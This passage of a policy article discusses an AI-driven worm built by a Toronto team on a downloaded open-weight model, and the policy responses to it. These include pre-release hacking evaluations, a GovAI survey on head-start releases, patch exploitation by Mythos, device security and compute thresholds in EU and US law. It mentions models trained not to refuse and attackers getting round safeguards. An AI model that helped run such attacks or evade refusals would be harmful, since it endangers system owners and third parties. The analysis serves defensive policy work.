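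None of this affects an attacker who runs a downloaded model and has trained it not to refuse requests. Guan and colleagues, quoted by ReversingLabs, call centralised safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to this kind of worm.

That is true of the Toronto design but not of every attack that uses AI. Varun Chandrasekaran, the Illinois professor who commented on Anthropic's study, thinks people using AI to improve their attacks are a bigger threat right now than AI systems going rogue. Anyone who does this with a commercial model still has to get past the company's controls.

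Governments can try to counter worms that use downloaded models by influencing which models developers release, or by making the machines these worms would attack harder to break into.

### Should developers keep releasing open models?

One option is to test open-weight models for hacking ability before release. The Toronto team wants these tests to include a good harness, and its results are the best argument for that. The team got a small model to do what several evaluations had suggested such models could not, so a developer that relied on those evaluations could have released a dangerous model without realizing it.

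The best harness for a model may not exist yet when the model is tested. The Toronto team was still working on its harness in 2026, although the model it used dated from 2025. Even OpenAI's worst-case test of its own open-weight model used only a simple harness. A low score therefore shows only what the testers achieved with the tools they had, though a high score is a clear warning. Someone must also decide what score is too high, given that the same skill helps defenders find weaknesses in their own systems.

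Developers could also keep their most capable models on their own servers, which would let them cut off an attacker. It could also delay the arrival of free models that make fewer coding errors than the one the Toronto worm used.

Restrictions on releasing open-weight models would have to cover most of the leading developers, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which American or European rules might not influence much. Restrictions also would not affect models already in circulation, including the one in the Toronto worm.

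Opponents of restricting open models can point out that some defenders use them to keep security logs private, and that outside researchers can study them without the maker's permission. The Toronto experiment depended on an open model. A ban on new releases would immediately disadvantage law-abiding users, while criminals could keep using the models they already have.

This argument is strong for existing models but weaker for future ones, which criminals don't yet have and which may be much better at writing attacks.

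### What a four-month head start would achieve

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy nonprofit, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) about a compromise. The survey rounds took place between July 2025 and January 2026, and each had only 17 to 21 respondents.

The survey assumed a different danger from the one in Toronto. Respondents had to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop "elite exploits". These are attacks that take control of very widely used software over a network, without the victim doing anything. The flaw behind WannaCry made such an attack possible. Respondents then compared three ways of releasing the AI model:

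| Release policy | Who could use the model | Respondents' main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone, with no refusals | None listed, because this was the baseline |
| Restricted access | Customers of the company, with refusals and protection against attempts to bypass them | Skilled attackers could get round the safeguards or steal the model |
| Head start | Seven vetted organisations without refusals, and others with safeguards; after four months, anyone without refusals | Four months may be too short, and the later release could undo the benefit |

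The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either alternative to open release would reduce the risk of a worm causing over $10 billion in damage. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. They generally thought safeguards would work best against the least skilled attackers. Some noted that a company would still find it hard to tell a criminal from a legitimate security researcher.

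Halstead and Righetti do not name a best policy, because it is unclear whether AI that finds flaws will help attackers or defenders more over time. Their survey is better evidence that experts see some value in safeguards than of how much safeguards would help. The survey also predates Mythos, and the median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability only in the early 2030s. Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast conservative.

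A head start would help less against a worm like Toronto's. The seven organisations in the survey were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters. They could find and fix flaws in products that millions of people use, but they would not change a small company's passwords or fix its website's code. Such weaknesses accounted for about half of the worm's takeovers.

Even for flaws in major products, the head start helps only those who install the resulting patches. Attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes, and AI makes this faster. Halstead and Righetti report that in one test, Mythos built working demonstrations of attacks on 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. A company that took a month to install the patch would lose much of the benefit of early access.

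A similar head start already exists without any rule, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months. Defenders can use that time only if they have access to the closed models, and most organisations did not have access to Mythos.

Halstead and Righetti suggest that governments or companies could combine open release or a head start with subsidies for finding flaws. Apple, Google and Microsoft already spend roughly tens of millions of dollars each rewarding people who report flaws in their products. Rewards could improve widely used software whatever happens to open models, but they would not address ordinary misconfigurations.

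### Making machines harder to break into

Better security in software and on GPU hosts would help defend against attacks whatever model the attacker used, and it would not need an agreement between rival countries. It would also help against human intruders and conventional worms. It is the most promising option for the Toronto worm in particular, because that worm used known kinds of weakness that the owners of the affected systems could have repaired.

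The objection is that people have heard this advice for decades. Papernot told AFP that many owners don't install fixes that already exist, and that far more could go into securing computers. His examples included a neighbourhood coffee shop with an out-of-date computer.

The example also suggests why advice alone may fail. If the coffee shop's computer keeps working while a worm uses it to attack others, much of the harm falls on other people, so the owner has little reason to pay for prevention. That is an argument for making the companies that produce devices and software more responsible for prevention.

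The European Union had already adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024. Since September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, new products will also need secure default settings and security updates. Those rules would make it hard to sell a camera like the one in FakeCorp, which had an access key built into its software. But the Act cannot stop a company from reusing a password, and most older devices will stay in use for years.

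There are fewer GPU hosts than ordinary computers, and many of their owners can afford to protect them. Securing these hosts, as Lasic recommends, could deprive a worm of the computing power it needs to grow. But Anthropic's experiment with television boxes suggests that securing them may become less effective as smaller models improve.

### What current law covers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test for serious dangers and reduce them, even if the models are open-weight. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the category. Open-weight models outside this category are exempt from some of the duties that apply to closed ones.

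California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large AI developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. They do not exempt open-weight models either, but they cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold.

A model that fits on one GPU can easily fall below both thresholds. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For an illustrative model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

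**6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations**

This is about a quarter of the European threshold and less than 3% of the American one. Lawmakers based the thresholds on training compute because the largest models generally have the most dangerous abilities. The Toronto team got most of its improvement from the harness, which adds nothing to training compute.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI but had passed none. A federal power to block dangerous models could apply to a future open-weight model if the law's definitions covered it, but it would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

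Someone who released such a worm would be breaking much older laws. A US court convicted Robert Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for releasing a worm in 1988. The same law would apply to an attacker who used a language model, but police would have to identify the attacker to enforce it.
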